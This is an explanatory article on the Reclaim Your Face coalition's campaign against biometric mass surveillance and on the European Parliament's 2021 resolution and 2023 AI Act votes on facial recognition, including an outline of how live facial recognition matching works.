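# Reclaim Your Face and the European Parliament's votes to ban facial recognition

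## The campaign, the technology and how the Parliament decides

Reclaim Your Face is a coalition of civil society groups that campaigns for a European Union ban on biometric mass surveillance. The coalition uses this term for the indiscriminate or arbitrary monitoring of people's faces and other bodily features in public spaces. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, leads the coalition. The European Parliament has twice voted for much of what the coalition wants, although neither vote made anything illegal. The first vote, in October 2021, adopted a resolution on police use of artificial intelligence. The second, in June 2023, adopted the Parliament's negotiating position on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

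### Origins and demands

Twelve groups started the campaign on 12 November 2020. The launch announcement by Reclaim Your Face named seven of them: EDRi, Access Now, Hermes Center in Italy, Homo Digitalis in Greece, Bits of Freedom in the Netherlands, Iuridicum Remedium in Czechia and SHARE Foundation in Serbia. The other five were Privacy International, ARTICLE 19, Germany's Chaos Computer Club, Poland's Panoptykon Foundation and France's La Quadrature du Net. Partners from outside digital rights joined later, including Football Supporters Europe, the trade union federation UNI Europa and the LGBTQ+ group All Out. By May 2024 Reclaim Your Face (2024) counted over 110 organisations in 25 EU countries. The four Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on its list of supporters all belonged to the Greens/EFA or The Left, two of the smaller political groups.

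Most of the founders were already fighting camera systems in their own countries. EDRi's *Campaign “Reclaim Your Face” calls for a Ban on Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020) describes how the Italian city of Como tested facial recognition for months with no clear legal basis, until the national data protection authority asked the city to switch it off. After freedom of information requests failed in Belgrade, SHARE Foundation asked residents to photograph the new cameras and post their locations. Bits of Freedom showed that anyone could build a tool for stalkers from a public livestream and Amazon's Rekognition software.

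The founders argued from these cases that people who know they may be watched behave differently, and may stay away from a protest. They also argued that software can misread a gesture or a face and turn a passer-by into a suspect, who will probably never learn who was watching or why. Their first demands were similarly broad. EDRi's *10,000 people demand a ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2020) lists them as transparency, red lines and respect for humans.

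Reclaim Your Face made its precise demand in a European Citizens' Initiative (ECI), a petition that the European Commission must formally answer if it gathers one million valid signatures and meets minimums in seven member states. The Commission, which drafts EU laws, does not have to propose one in reply. The organisers asked for a ban on "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted" uses of biometrics that can lead to unlawful mass surveillance, according to the text reproduced in Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*. The ban was to cover companies as well as public bodies, and trials as well as permanent systems.

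The ban requested in the petition's annex is broader than the one in its main text. The main text covers only uses that can lead to "unnecessary or disproportionate" interference with rights, which might allow a court to approve a narrow search for one suspect. In the annex, the organisers asked for an explicit ban on biometric identification and profiling in publicly accessible spaces, including online ones, because they considered such surveillance inherently disproportionate. The campaign later lobbied for this broader ban.

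The organisers also had to explain why Europe needed a new law, since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its counterpart for police, the Law Enforcement Directive, already restrict the use of biometric data. They argued that both contain broad exceptions, and that regulators and courts were striking down systems one at a time, after installation. Examples include Como and the French football club FC Metz, whose experimental stadium system the French regulator ruled unlawful in February 2021. A defender of the existing rules could cite the same two cases as proof that the rules work. The annex also cites a survey finding that 83% of Europeans oppose sharing their face data with authorities, but this does not show that they support a ban.

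### The signatures, and the figure of 250,000

The European Commission (2021) registered the initiative on 7 January 2021, and signing opened on 17 February. The organisers would normally have had twelve months to collect signatures, but because of the pandemic the Commission extended the period to 1 August 2022, the closing date on Reclaim Your Face's *Statement of Support Form for the European Citizens' Initiative* (2021). The operation was small, with about €47,000 in declared funding up to August 2021, all but €2,000 of it from EDRi.

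The initiative collected 78,092 signatures, under 8% of its target, according to Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?*. Germans supplied almost 30,000 of them, less than half of Germany's national minimum of 67,680. The Commission therefore never had to reply. In its closing post, *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), the campaign pointed out that all six initiatives that had ever reached a million signatures used targeted advertising on social media, which it had refused to buy on privacy grounds. That may explain part of the gap.

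The campaign has since used much larger numbers. In spring 2022, Reclaim Your Face said 71,000 people were behind the citizens' initiative, which matches the petition counter at the time. On the day of the Parliament's vote in June 2023, EDRi put the number at over 250,000 people across Europe in a press release that EUbusiness carried as *EU Parliament calls for ban of public facial recognition* (2023). EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) refers to a "quarter of a million people" who supported the campaign's demand, and EDRi (2024) repeated the figure when it presented its annual report. EDRi does not explain in any of these texts what it counted.

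The number cannot be signatures on the citizens' initiative, which had closed ten months earlier at 78,092, the only support figure that rests on a formal collection of signatures. A change in the method of counting seems likelier than a surge of new support. On 9 May 2023, five weeks before the vote, EDRi's *Will MEPs ban Biometric Mass Surveillance in key EU AI Act vote?* (2023) still had "tens of thousands" of people, and Reclaim Your Face's *France becomes the first European country to legalise biometric surveillance*, from about the same time, has "close to 100 thousand". EDRi may have added signatories of other petitions, or some of the partner organisations' own members, whom the campaign had put at over half a million in August 2022. By May 2024 EDRi was claiming to represent over a million people, again without a breakdown.

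### How facial recognition works

Live facial recognition is a form of remote biometric identification (RBI), which means identifying people at a distance, without their taking part, by comparing their faces, gait or other bodily features with a database. A typical police system works like this:

1. The police assemble a watchlist of photographs of the people they are looking for. Software turns each photograph into a face template, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. A neural network computes the numbers in such a way that two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of two different people usually do not.
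2. A camera films a street or a station entrance, and the software picks out every face in the image.
3. The same network turns each of those faces into a template.
4. The computer compares each new template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors **a** and **b**: **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|). The closer it is to 1, the more alike the faces.
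5. If a score passes a threshold that the operator has chosen, the system sends an alert, and an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the software miss more people who are on the watchlist. Because almost nobody in a crowd is on the list, even a small error rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera, 20 of them are on the watchlist, and the software wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. The officers will get about 50 false alerts and at most 20 correct ones. Something like this happened at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where police facial recognition wrongly flagged about 2,000 people as possible criminals, according to a BBC report that Football Supporters Europe cited on the Reclaim Your Face website.

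Better software reduces such errors, so objections based only on accuracy weaken over time. The campaign's main objection applies however accurate the system is, because the system has to scan all 50,000 to find the 20. This is what campaigners mean by "indiscriminate". British police forces, which use live systems, reply that the software almost immediately deletes the template of anyone who does not match. The two sides disagree about whether a scan that leaves no record still intrudes on the person scanned.

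Several other technologies use the same cameras or templates, but the legal texts treat them differently. Unlocking a phone with one's face is verification, in which the phone compares the owner's face with a single stored template and the owner takes part knowingly. EDRi has never targeted it. Biometric categorisation sorts people by bodily data into groups such as ethnicity or gender. It needs no watchlist, because the software can label people without identifying them. Emotion recognition, which infers feelings or intentions from biometric data, does not need one either. The petition's organisers argued that claims to predict emotions or behaviour have no reliable scientific basis.

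The law also distinguishes types of RBI by timing. In real-time RBI, capture, comparison and identification happen at once or nearly so. In post RBI, also called retrospective identification, the police compare recorded material later, for example by searching a database of photographs for a face from security footage. This gives investigators time to check a match before anyone acts on it, which is one reason to regulate post RBI more lightly. The campaigners consider it at least as dangerous as real-time RBI, because the authorities can search months of recordings to find out who attended a meeting or spoke to a journalist. They also say it is far more common than live use.

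### Resolutions, negotiating positions and laws

Only the Commission can propose a law such as the AI Act. The Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, then both have to approve the text. The Parliament can also state its opinion on any subject at any time. A committee drafts a report, all the MEPs vote on it in plenary, and the outcome is a non-binding own-initiative resolution. The October 2021 vote was on such a resolution. Reclaim Your Face acknowledged that the resolution was not binding, but celebrated the vote as a strong indication of the Parliament's position on the AI Act.

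A negotiating position is a set of amendments to a law that the Commission has already proposed. The work starts in committee, where an MEP called the rapporteur drafts the text and negotiates it with shadow rapporteurs, the MEPs who follow it for the other political groups. The committees on civil liberties (LIBE) and on the internal market (IMCO) handled the AI Act jointly, so it had two rapporteurs: Brando Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew. MEPs table amendments, the rapporteurs and shadows merge them into compromises, and the committees vote. The plenary can then adopt, change or reject the committees' text.

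The negotiating position that the plenary adopts is still not law. The Parliament's negotiators take it into trilogues, which are closed talks with the Council and the Commission, and the Parliament and the Council then hold a final vote on the resulting text. The Council can ignore a resolution, but it has to bargain over a negotiating position because it cannot pass the law without the Parliament. MEPs also have to write a negotiating position in words that a court might one day apply, whereas a resolution can call for a ban without defining exactly what it covers.

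### The Commission's 2021 proposal and its critics

The Commission presented its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft would ban real-time RBI by police in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions: searching for specific victims of crime, including missing children; preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. Each member state could choose whether to allow these uses. A judge or an independent authority would have to approve each use in advance, except in an emergency. The Commission classed all other RBI, including post RBI, as high-risk, so developers could sell it if they met safety and documentation requirements. For most emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, the draft required only that operators tell people about the system.

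Reclaim Your Face has called the draft a direct result of work by groups like itself. This overstates their influence on the law as a whole, since the annex to the campaign's own petition already mentions an "upcoming" Commission initiative on AI. The claim is more plausible for the partial ban. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 treated RBI only as high-risk, and the Commission moved towards prohibition while the campaign was active. However, the timing does not show why the Commission changed its position.

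The campaigners had three complaints about the ban: it left out post RBI, it applied only to police, and its exceptions were so wide that governments could use them as a blueprint for the surveillance it was meant to stop. The second is the weakest, because the GDPR already forbids most biometric identification by shops and other private operators, though with the exceptions that the petition's organisers had complained about. The third is the most serious. EDRi wrote that the draft would have allowed cameras on every street to look for crimes such as smuggling exotic plants. The plant example has a basis in the draft, because the Commission took its list of serious crimes from the rules on the European arrest warrant. That list includes trafficking in endangered plants, provided that national law sets a maximum sentence of at least three years. "Every street" is an exaggeration, because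 each use needs approval. But police can search live footage for a missing child only if the cameras and software are already in place, so a city that wants them for rare emergencies has to keep them installed all the time.

The EU's data protection authorities wanted a much broader ban. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. They adopted a joint opinion on the draft on 18 June 2021 (Pingen, 2021, *EDPB/EDPS Joint Opinion on Commission's AI Proposal*). In it, the EDPB and EDPS (2021) called for a general ban on any use of AI to recognise human features automatically in publicly accessible spaces. Computer Weekly reported that the ban was to cover faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voices and keystrokes, in any context. It would therefore have applied to both live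 and later use, by police and by anyone else, without exceptions. The heads of the two bodies, Andrea Jelinek and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said that RBI would mean "the end of anonymity" in these spaces.

The opinion was advisory, but it carried weight because it came from the regulators who enforce the EU's existing privacy law. Reclaim Your Face later listed it among its successes at EU level. The EDPS, at least, had taken a similar position before anyone signed the petition. In the annex that the Commission registered in January 2021, the organisers had quoted the EDPS calling for a halt to automated recognition in public spaces, with almost the same list of features as in the opinion.

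## The October 2021 resolution on AI in policing

The Parliament's first vote was on a report by Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian member of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), about the use of artificial intelligence by police and courts. The civil liberties committee (LIBE) approved it on 29 June 2021, eleven days after the EU's data protection authorities had called for a general ban. Paulic's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities* reports that the committee voted 36 to 24, with 6 abstentions. In October the full Parliament adopted the report as a resolution, and many people took this as a vote to ban facial recognition. A typical headline was Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021).

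MEPs asked for several bans, one of which covers faces, but they asked only for a moratorium on most police use of facial recognition.

### What the MEPs asked for

The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), has 36 numbered paragraphs, five of which are most relevant here.

Paragraph 24 is about predictive policing, the use of data to forecast who will offend or where crime will occur. MEPs wrote that Parliament "opposes" police use of AI to predict the behaviour of individuals or groups in order to identify likely criminals, which is weaker wording than the calls for bans elsewhere in the text. This opposition does not seem to cover forecasts about places, such as maps of streets where burglaries are likely. Earlier in the same paragraph, MEPs wrote that predictions cannot be the "sole basis" for an intervention,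 which seems inconsistent with ruling them out entirely.

The MEPs' evidence came from a committee visit to the United States in February 2020. Police in New York City and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told the committee that they had dropped predictive programmes as ineffective and discriminatory, and had turned to community policing. MEPs added that this had led to a fall in crime, but gave no figures. A few lines earlier, they had criticised predictive software for finding correlations without establishing causes.

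In paragraph 26, MEPs called for a permanent ban on the automated analysis or recognition of "other human features" in publicly accessible spaces. They listed gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice, and other biometric and behavioural signals. "Other" means other than faces, which paragraph 25 covers. The list closely matches the one in the data protection authorities' opinion, except that the authorities also included faces, which they listed first.

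Police identification of faces comes in paragraph 27, where MEPs asked for a moratorium. They set four conditions for lifting it:

1. The technical standards fully comply with fundamental rights.
2. The results are free of bias and discrimination.
3. The law provides strict safeguards against misuse, and strict democratic control.
4. There is empirical evidence that the technology is necessary and proportionate.

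The moratorium's only exception is for identifying victims of crime. According to Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's files, the moratorium and this exception were already in the committee's version.

In paragraph 28, MEPs called for a ban on police use of private facial recognition databases. They had in mind Clearview AI, an American company that had collected more than three billion pictures from social networks and other websites. They also wanted member states to require police to disclose whether they used Clearview AI.

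Paragraph 31 contains the resolution's strongest demand on facial recognition. MEPs asked the Commission for a "ban" on police processing of biometric data, "including facial images", wherever this leads to mass surveillance in public places. The Commission was to use infringement proceedings if necessary. These are cases against member states for breaking existing EU law, so MEPs evidently thought that some of this surveillance might already be illegal. They also asked the Commission to stop funding biometric research likely to result in indiscriminate mass surveillance.

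### Ban and moratorium

A moratorium can initially have the same effect as a ban, but it leaves open the possibility that better software, laws or evidence will make the practice acceptable. Someone who wants a ban thinks the practice is wrong however well it works. None of the four conditions in paragraph 27 would resolve the campaign's main objection, that live systems scan everyone.

The moratorium still covered more than the ban in the Commission's draft AI Act, which applied only to live identification in public spaces, with exceptions. Paragraph 27 was not limited to live identification or public spaces, so it would also have stopped the police from searching their databases for a face from old security footage. MEPs set no end date and did not name a body to decide when the conditions had been met. The suspension could have lasted for decades, or a government could have declared the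 conditions met within a year.

The drafting is also flawed. In paragraph 25, MEPs used "identification" for matching a photograph against a database, and "detection" for picking out faces from live cameras and matching them. The moratorium applies to systems with "the function of identification", so a very literal reading would exclude live cameras, the use that worried people most. MEPs probably did not intend this, since a live system also identifies people, but a binding law would have had to settle the point.

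How much paragraph 31 would ban depends on the meaning of "mass surveillance", which the resolution does not define. The campaign counts any live facial recognition in a public place as mass surveillance. On that reading, MEPs asked for a permanent ban on live police use and a moratorium on the rest. On a narrower reading, a short, court-approved search for one suspect is targeted and so escapes the ban. Other parts of the text fit the narrower reading better. In paragraph 25, MEPs wrote that police facial recognition "should be limited to clearly warranted purposes", and in paragraph 30 that biometric identification by police should always count as high-risk and meet additional requirements. Neither rule would be needed if all such police use were to end. Paragraph 6, in which MEPs wanted to ban applications that merely "could result" in mass surveillance, supports the campaign's reading,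 as does their later vote against an amendment that would have written court-approved exceptions into paragraph 31.

The text therefore shows that MEPs called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance by police, including by facial recognition, but not for a permanent ban on facial recognition as such. In the Parliament's press release, reproduced in CDE Almería's *Use of artificial intelligence by the police*, Vitanov likewise said "we are calling for a moratorium" on police facial recognition, and spoke separately of opposing mass surveillance.

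The campaign's own account was accurate too. Reclaim Your Face's *Our voices have been heard* goes through the resolution by paragraph, with the moratorium under paragraph 27 and the ban under paragraph 31. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a member of the campaign, was less careful. Its *Civic voices heard* (2021) has "facial recognition ban" in the headline and puts facial recognition first among the things to be banned in public spaces, though it also lists the moratorium further down.

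### Three amendments and two letters

Before the plenary vote, the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in the Parliament, tabled three amendments to paragraphs 24, 27 and 31. Computer Weekly's *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police* quotes from all three.

The first would have replaced the opposition to predictive policing with a call for police to use it with "the utmost caution" and with safeguards against bias. The second would have deleted the moratorium and asked instead for better technical standards and stronger democratic oversight. In the third, the EPP wanted the Commission to withhold research funding only from mass surveillance that broke EU or national law. It also proposed that AI-enabled mass surveillance should stay legal where "strictly necessary for very specific objectives", with a judge's prior approval and limits on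 place and time. The group did not try to amend the permanent ban on gait and voice recognition or the ban on private face databases.

The third amendment resembles the Commission's approach of a general rule with narrow exceptions. But the EPP accepted that it was making exceptions for mass surveillance, which made its opponents' case easier to argue.

EDRi answered with an open letter on 4 October. At first 39 organisations signed, and three more joined from 5 October, making 42 including EDRi (Chander and Jakubowska, 2021, *EDRi and 41 human rights organisations call on the European Parliament*). The signatories argued that the amendments would allow discriminatory predictive policing and mass biometric surveillance, undermining the presumption of innocence and the right to a fair trial. They called the committee's version "the most balanced and proportional stance". This was a compromise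 for groups that wanted a complete ban, because paragraph 27 of that version contained only a moratorium.

In a second letter, 25 MEPs wrote to their colleagues. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member of the Greens/EFA group, published it. Thirteen signatories came from the Greens/EFA, five from S&D, two from Renew and one from The Left, and four belonged to no group. Brando Benifei signed as rapporteur for the AI Act, so the MEP who would negotiate the binding law took a public position on facial recognition well before the Parliament settled its own.

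Patrick Breyer's jointly signed *Vote today, to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!* (2021) warned that the amendments would set "a terrible precedent" for the AI Act. It called the EPP's procedural safeguards a "fig leaf" and said that real-time biometric surveillance had never prevented a terrorist attack. It gave no source for this claim, which would be hard to prove either way. It also argued that the European Court of Justice had consistently struck down the indiscriminate processing of personal data. The judgment it linked to, from 2014, concerned the storage of telephone and internet records. That judgment supports the argument by analogy, but the court had not ruled on cameras.

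### The debate

MEPs debated the report on the evening of 4 October. According to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2021), Vitanov made two arguments about facial recognition. He first cited cases of wrongful arrest, and said that the victims were always the poor, immigrants, people of colour or Eastern Europeans. He also argued that if the police could recognise everyone in a crowd, people might stop going to strikes and demonstrations. The first argument fits a moratorium, since engineers can reduce errors, but the second fits a ban, since a more accurate system would make the loss of anonymity worse. In his speech, Vitanov did not separate the arguments or quite choose between the two policies. He asked for "clear red lines" and for laws that could "possibly ban" some applications.

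Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian who spoke for the EPP, replied that it was "too easy to argue for moratoria or bans" without considering the work of police officers. He wanted them to have facial recognition in public spaces, provided the law guaranteed fundamental rights and left no room for bias. He said legislators should judge each use in its context rather than single out technologies, considering its necessity and proportionality, its limits in time and place, and its oversight. He also argued that the matter was urgent because organised crime, terrorism and child abuse were moving online, but this argument was weaker, since street cameras are of little help there.

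The Commissioner for Home Affairs, Ylva Johansson, also gave examples that were good reasons to let police use AI, but not to let them identify passers-by. She described how Dutch police caught the suspected killers of the journalist Peter R. de Vries within an hour, but they did it with camera systems and a fragment of a number plate. She also cited 3,000 terabytes of data that one German state had seized in child abuse investigations, and hundreds of millions of criminals' messages that police had captured from encrypted phone networks. The resolution would have left most such work alone, but in the abuse cases investigators could have searched the pictures only for the faces of victims, not for those of abusers.

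Johansson agreed that there was "no room for mass surveillance in our society" and defended the Commission's draft, with its exceptions for live identification, as consistent with that principle. She could therefore endorse the aim of paragraph 31 almost word for word while supporting live facial recognition in some cases. Benifei, speaking for S&D, said that the Parliament should delete the exceptions from the AI Act because the risk of abuse was too great.

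Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak from the conservative ECR group, raised an objection that nobody really answered. He said that algorithms make mistakes but so do people, and that legislators should compare the two honestly and choose whichever works better. He cited New Jersey's reform of pre-trial detention as a success. The comparison is a fair test for software that advises a judge on one defendant, but it is less useful for live cameras, because no police officer could ever check every face in a station against a list of thousands.

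### Do false alerts outnumber correct ones?

In the resolution's preamble, MEPs wrote that when the police use algorithms routinely, false alerts can far outnumber correct ones, even if the false positive rate is small. The MEPs' letter contains this claim in nearly the same words, but with "would" instead of "can".

In an illustrative case, 100,000 people pass a camera and 10 of them are wanted. The system finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,990, or about 100 people. The police get about 109 alerts, and about 92% of them are wrong.

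The 0.1% is the false positive rate, the share of innocent passers-by whom the system flags. The 92% is the share of alerts that are false. If *N* people pass, *W* of them are wanted, *h* is the proportion of wanted people whom the system finds and *f* is the false positive rate, then

share of alerts that are false = *f*(*N* − *W*) / (*f*(*N* − *W*) + *hW*).

The letter also gives "false alarm rates of up to 99%", which Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* changed to "error rates of up to 99%". The figure is possible only as the share of alerts that are false. A reader of the press release could easily mistake it for a false positive rate, but a system with a false positive rate of 99% would flag almost everyone who walked by and be useless to police.

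Whether the claim holds in practice depends mainly on *f*. In the example, false alerts would equal correct ones at a false positive rate of about one in 11,000, and some police forces now report far lower rates. Between September 2024 and September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests with the technology and reported ten false alerts from more than 3 million faces scanned, or about one in 300,000. At that false positive rate, scanning the 100,000 people in the example would produce nine correct alerts and about a one-in-three chance of a false one.

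These are the force's own figures, from a city outside the EU, and they leave out the wanted people whom the cameras missed, but they still contradict the letter, which said "would". The resolution said "can", which remains correct because a force with worse software or a lower threshold could still get mostly false alerts. The London police also scanned more than 3,000 faces for every arrest, which shows why the campaign does not base its case on accuracy.

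### The votes

The plenary rejected all three EPP amendments and adopted the resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. Sources differ on the date. Computer Weekly and ECNL give 5 October, while the official text and Pingen's *EP Resolution on AI in Criminal Law and Policing* (2021) give 6 October. Mangin's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*, a bulletin that went to press before the result was known, reported that MEPs rejected the amendments on 5 October and held the final vote later that day. The European Parliament's *Result of roll-call votes* (2021) for 6 October has no entry for Vitanov's report. MEPs almost certainly voted on 5 October, and the Parliament dated the resolution 6 October, when the result was known.

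The vote followed group lines closely. *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance* (Rogal, 2021) found that the EPP voted against with seven exceptions, and that S&D, Renew and the Greens/EFA voted in favour without exception. The EPP had about 180 members, so at least 70 of the votes against came from outside it. Most were probably from ECR and the far-right Identity and Democracy group, whose speakers had attacked the report in the debate.

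Reclaim Your Face called the result "clear evidence that our voices have been heard", and noted that over 61,000 people had signed its petition by then. At least one MEP, the German Green Alexandra Geese, had cited the signatures when she criticised the EPP's amendments. It is harder to show that the campaign changed any votes in October. About 55% of those voting had backed the report in committee, and the share was about the same in plenary, after the letters. Whole groups voted together, so there were few undecided MEPs to persuade.

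Campaigners' influence is easier to trace in what MEPs said. Fair Trials' *MEPs approve report opposing predictive AI* points out that Vitanov drew on the group's report *Automating Injustice* when he told the plenary that predictive systems punish people for things they have not done. Fair Trials, a criminal justice group that had signed EDRi's letter, had called for a ban on such systems in September, more than two months after the committee settled its wording.

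## How the campaign lobbied MEPs and how the 2023 vote was won

After October 2021 the campaign had a majority in plenary but no law. To get one, it had to persuade the people drafting the Parliament's amendments to the AI Act, above all the two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. Benifei already supported it. He had signed the MEPs' letter against biometric mass surveillance and told the plenary that the exceptions in the Commission's draft should be removed.

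Tudorache said in 2021 that he did not think a prohibition was the right approach to remote biometric identification (RBI), according to Reclaim Your Face's *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance*. In the debate Mangin reported, he called technology "a tool" and argued for investing in it until it was "good enough to serve our values". He was talking about AI in policing generally, and about using it to reduce prejudice, so this was not quite a defence of live facial recognition.

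### The rapporteurs' first draft

The rapporteurs' disagreement shaped their first joint text, dated 20 April 2022. In *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament*, Benifei and Tudorache (2022) explained that it contained the points on which they "could easily agree". Facial recognition was evidently not one of them, as they did not change the Commission's recitals on RBI, the passages that explain the reasons for the rules. The only new prohibition they mentioned in their explanatory statement was on predictive policing.

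The Commission had classed software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime as high-risk, so police could use it under certain conditions. The rapporteurs wanted to ban it where it relied on profiling and individual risk assessment, because they thought it violated human dignity and the presumption of innocence. This was firmer than the 2021 resolution, in which MEPs had only "opposed" such predictions. Like the resolution, the ban would probably not have covered forecasts of where crimes will happen.

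The rapporteurs also changed some definitions, which would affect what any later ban covered. The Commission had defined emotion recognition and biometric categorisation by their use of biometric data, meaning data that can identify a particular person. Software that infers stress from a pulse or boredom from posture may not need such data, so its maker could have argued that the rules did not apply. To close this gap, the rapporteurs added a category of "biometrics-based data", which includes facial expressions, movements, voice, gait and keystrokes whether or not they identify anyone. They also extended emotion recognition to cover inferring thoughts and states of mind, and biometric categorisation to cover sorting people by health, ability or personality.

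### The letter of May 2022 and the meeting with Tudorache

MEPs on the two lead committees could table their own amendments until June, and the campaign timed its lobbying to that deadline. On 10 May, 53 organisations, more than a dozen of them based outside the EU in countries including Peru and South Korea, sent MEPs an open letter, which ARTICLE 19 (2022) published. They asked for amendments to address the campaign's three complaints about the Commission's ban: it applied only to police, omitted post RBI and allowed exceptions. They also asked MEPs to stop discriminatory or manipulative biometric categorisation and to "properly address" emotion recognition, a vaguer demand than the others.

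The letter's main legal argument was that the Commission's partial ban could be worse than none. The signatories said existing data protection law should already prohibit most of these practices, so a new law that banned live identification but listed exceptions for police would in effect give police a legal basis they lacked. This argument depends on how strict the existing law is, and the Commission would have replied that its draft added conditions to what was already possible.

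The signatories also proposed a definition of "remote" based on where the device is and what it can do. A camera would count as remote if it stood far enough away to scan several people and could in theory identify one of them without their knowledge. Putting up a warning sign would not exempt a camera, but passport gates would remain legal.

At about the same time, campaigners from Italy, Germany, France and Belgium met Tudorache, Benifei and Birgit Sippel, a German S&D member. After the meeting Tudorache announced that he would personally table amendments for a wider ban, and called RBI "clearly highly intrusive", according to Reclaim Your Face. In June he tabled amendments that met all the campaign's demands except the one on post RBI, and Benifei asked for the full ban.

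### How the campaign counted 177 MEPs

MEPs tabled hundreds of amendments on biometrics in June 2022. In September the campaign announced that 177 MEPs from six of the seven political groups supported a stronger ban on remote biometric identification (RBI), and that 24 of them had sought a complete ban. A caption in EDRi's *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* (2022), a copy of the campaign's article, makes the stronger claim that all 177 tabled amendments.

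The campaign does not show how it reached its total of 177 MEPs, but its figures add up in only one obvious way. Some of the 24 MEPs were rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs, or had tabled amendments on behalf of their whole group, so the campaign counted the colleagues they represented and arrived at 158. It then added 18 MEPs who wanted a full ban on live identification only, and one who wanted to remove the exceptions. Of the 177, 43 had personally put their names to an amendment of this kind, and the other 134 were colleagues of someone who had.

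The campaign credited its supporters with their whole political group, which has some logic, since groups usually follow their lead negotiator. But it counted its opponents one by one. It found three MEPs, all from the EPP, who wanted RBI classed as high-risk and not banned, and 14 who wanted a less restrictive ban. Both of the EPP's shadow rapporteurs were among the 14. If the campaign had credited them with their whole group too, it would have counted about 180 MEPs as opponents.

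Counting only named individuals gives a fairer comparison. On the campaign's figures, 43 MEPs wanted a stronger ban, 17 wanted a weaker one or none, and seven tabled amendments in both directions. Those who wanted a stronger ban were therefore about 64% of these 67 MEPs. That is a real lead, although MEPs who table amendments on a subject may not be typical of the rest.

### November 2022

The campaign brought more than 20 activists to Brussels from 6 to 9 November 2022. According to Reclaim Your Face's *Our movement gathered in Brussels*, they held over 15 meetings with legislators from the Parliament and the Council, and less experienced activists worked in teams with someone who had lobbied before. On 8 November they spoke at an event in the Parliament, with over 90 people in the room and another 30 online.

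Ten MEPs from four groups hosted the event. The programme, Greens/EFA's *Stopping Biometric Mass Surveillance in Europe* (2022), lists Benifei, Sippel and Petar Vitanov from S&D, three Greens, two members of The Left, and Karen Melchior and Svenja Hahn from Renew. Tudorache, also from Renew, was not a host. Biometric Update's *Newest leak of EU’s AI Act doesn’t satisfy naysayers on biometric surveillance* reported that the MEPs present would not approve the AI Act without a ban. The article relied heavily on posts by Patrick Breyer, who had opened the event. Most of the hosts had already held this view for a year or more, so the meeting probably did more to keep allies committed than to convert anyone.

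The activists also took a letter from 24 organisations to Germany's representation to the EU. Germany's coalition government had publicly promised to support a ban on biometric mass surveillance. The organisations wanted it to argue for one in the Council, and seem to have doubted that it would.

### The committee deal

By the spring of 2023 the negotiators had a compromise that fell between the rapporteurs' positions of the previous June. It banned live identification in publicly accessible spaces without exceptions, as both rapporteurs had wanted. It also banned retrospective identification (post RBI), which Benifei had asked for and Tudorache had not, but allowed police to use it for serious crimes with a court's permission. The EPP had won this exception but still opposed the ban on live identification, and the two lead committees held a separate vote on that ban on 11 May.

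The rapporteurs had expected a close result. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* reported that the ban instead passed by 58 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions. The majority was less safe than that margin suggests, because if everyone who abstained had voted against, the result would have been 58 to 46, close to what the rapporteurs had feared.

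The committees then approved the whole report by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023), though Agence Europe gave 84 in favour. This vote is weak evidence of MEPs' views on facial recognition, because most were evidently judging the AI Act as a whole. Of the 29 EPP members who voted, 26 supported the report even though it contained a ban that their group opposed. No member of The Left voted in favour, and four voted against, including Kateřina Konečná and Anne-Sophie Pelletier, two of the four MEPs on the campaign's list of supporters.

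EDRi later wrote that MEPs from all seven groups had agreed to the deal. That may be true of the talks on biometrics, but the roll call shows support from only six groups for the report that contained the deal.

Before the 7 June deadline for plenary amendments, the EPP tabled several that would have restored the Commission's three exceptions for live identification. This surprised the rest of the Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*, because the group had agreed to a compromise in which it gave up those exceptions and obtained one for court-approved post RBI. That article places the compromise after the committee vote, but Agence Europe's May article shows that the post RBI exception was already in the text the committees adopted.

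In the EPP's defence, it had never hidden its opposition to the live ban, and it had insisted on a separate vote because it did not accept that part of the text. It broke a promise only if the deal was a package, which the other groups plainly thought it was. Benifei accused the EPP of trying to "politicise" the issue. "It's better to respect pacts. Otherwise, you lose face," he said after the plenary vote.

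### The votes of 14 June 2023

The plenary adopted the negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. As in committee, the total is a poor measure of support for the ban. Benifei said that a very large majority of the EPP had voted for the report, hours after the group tried to change it.

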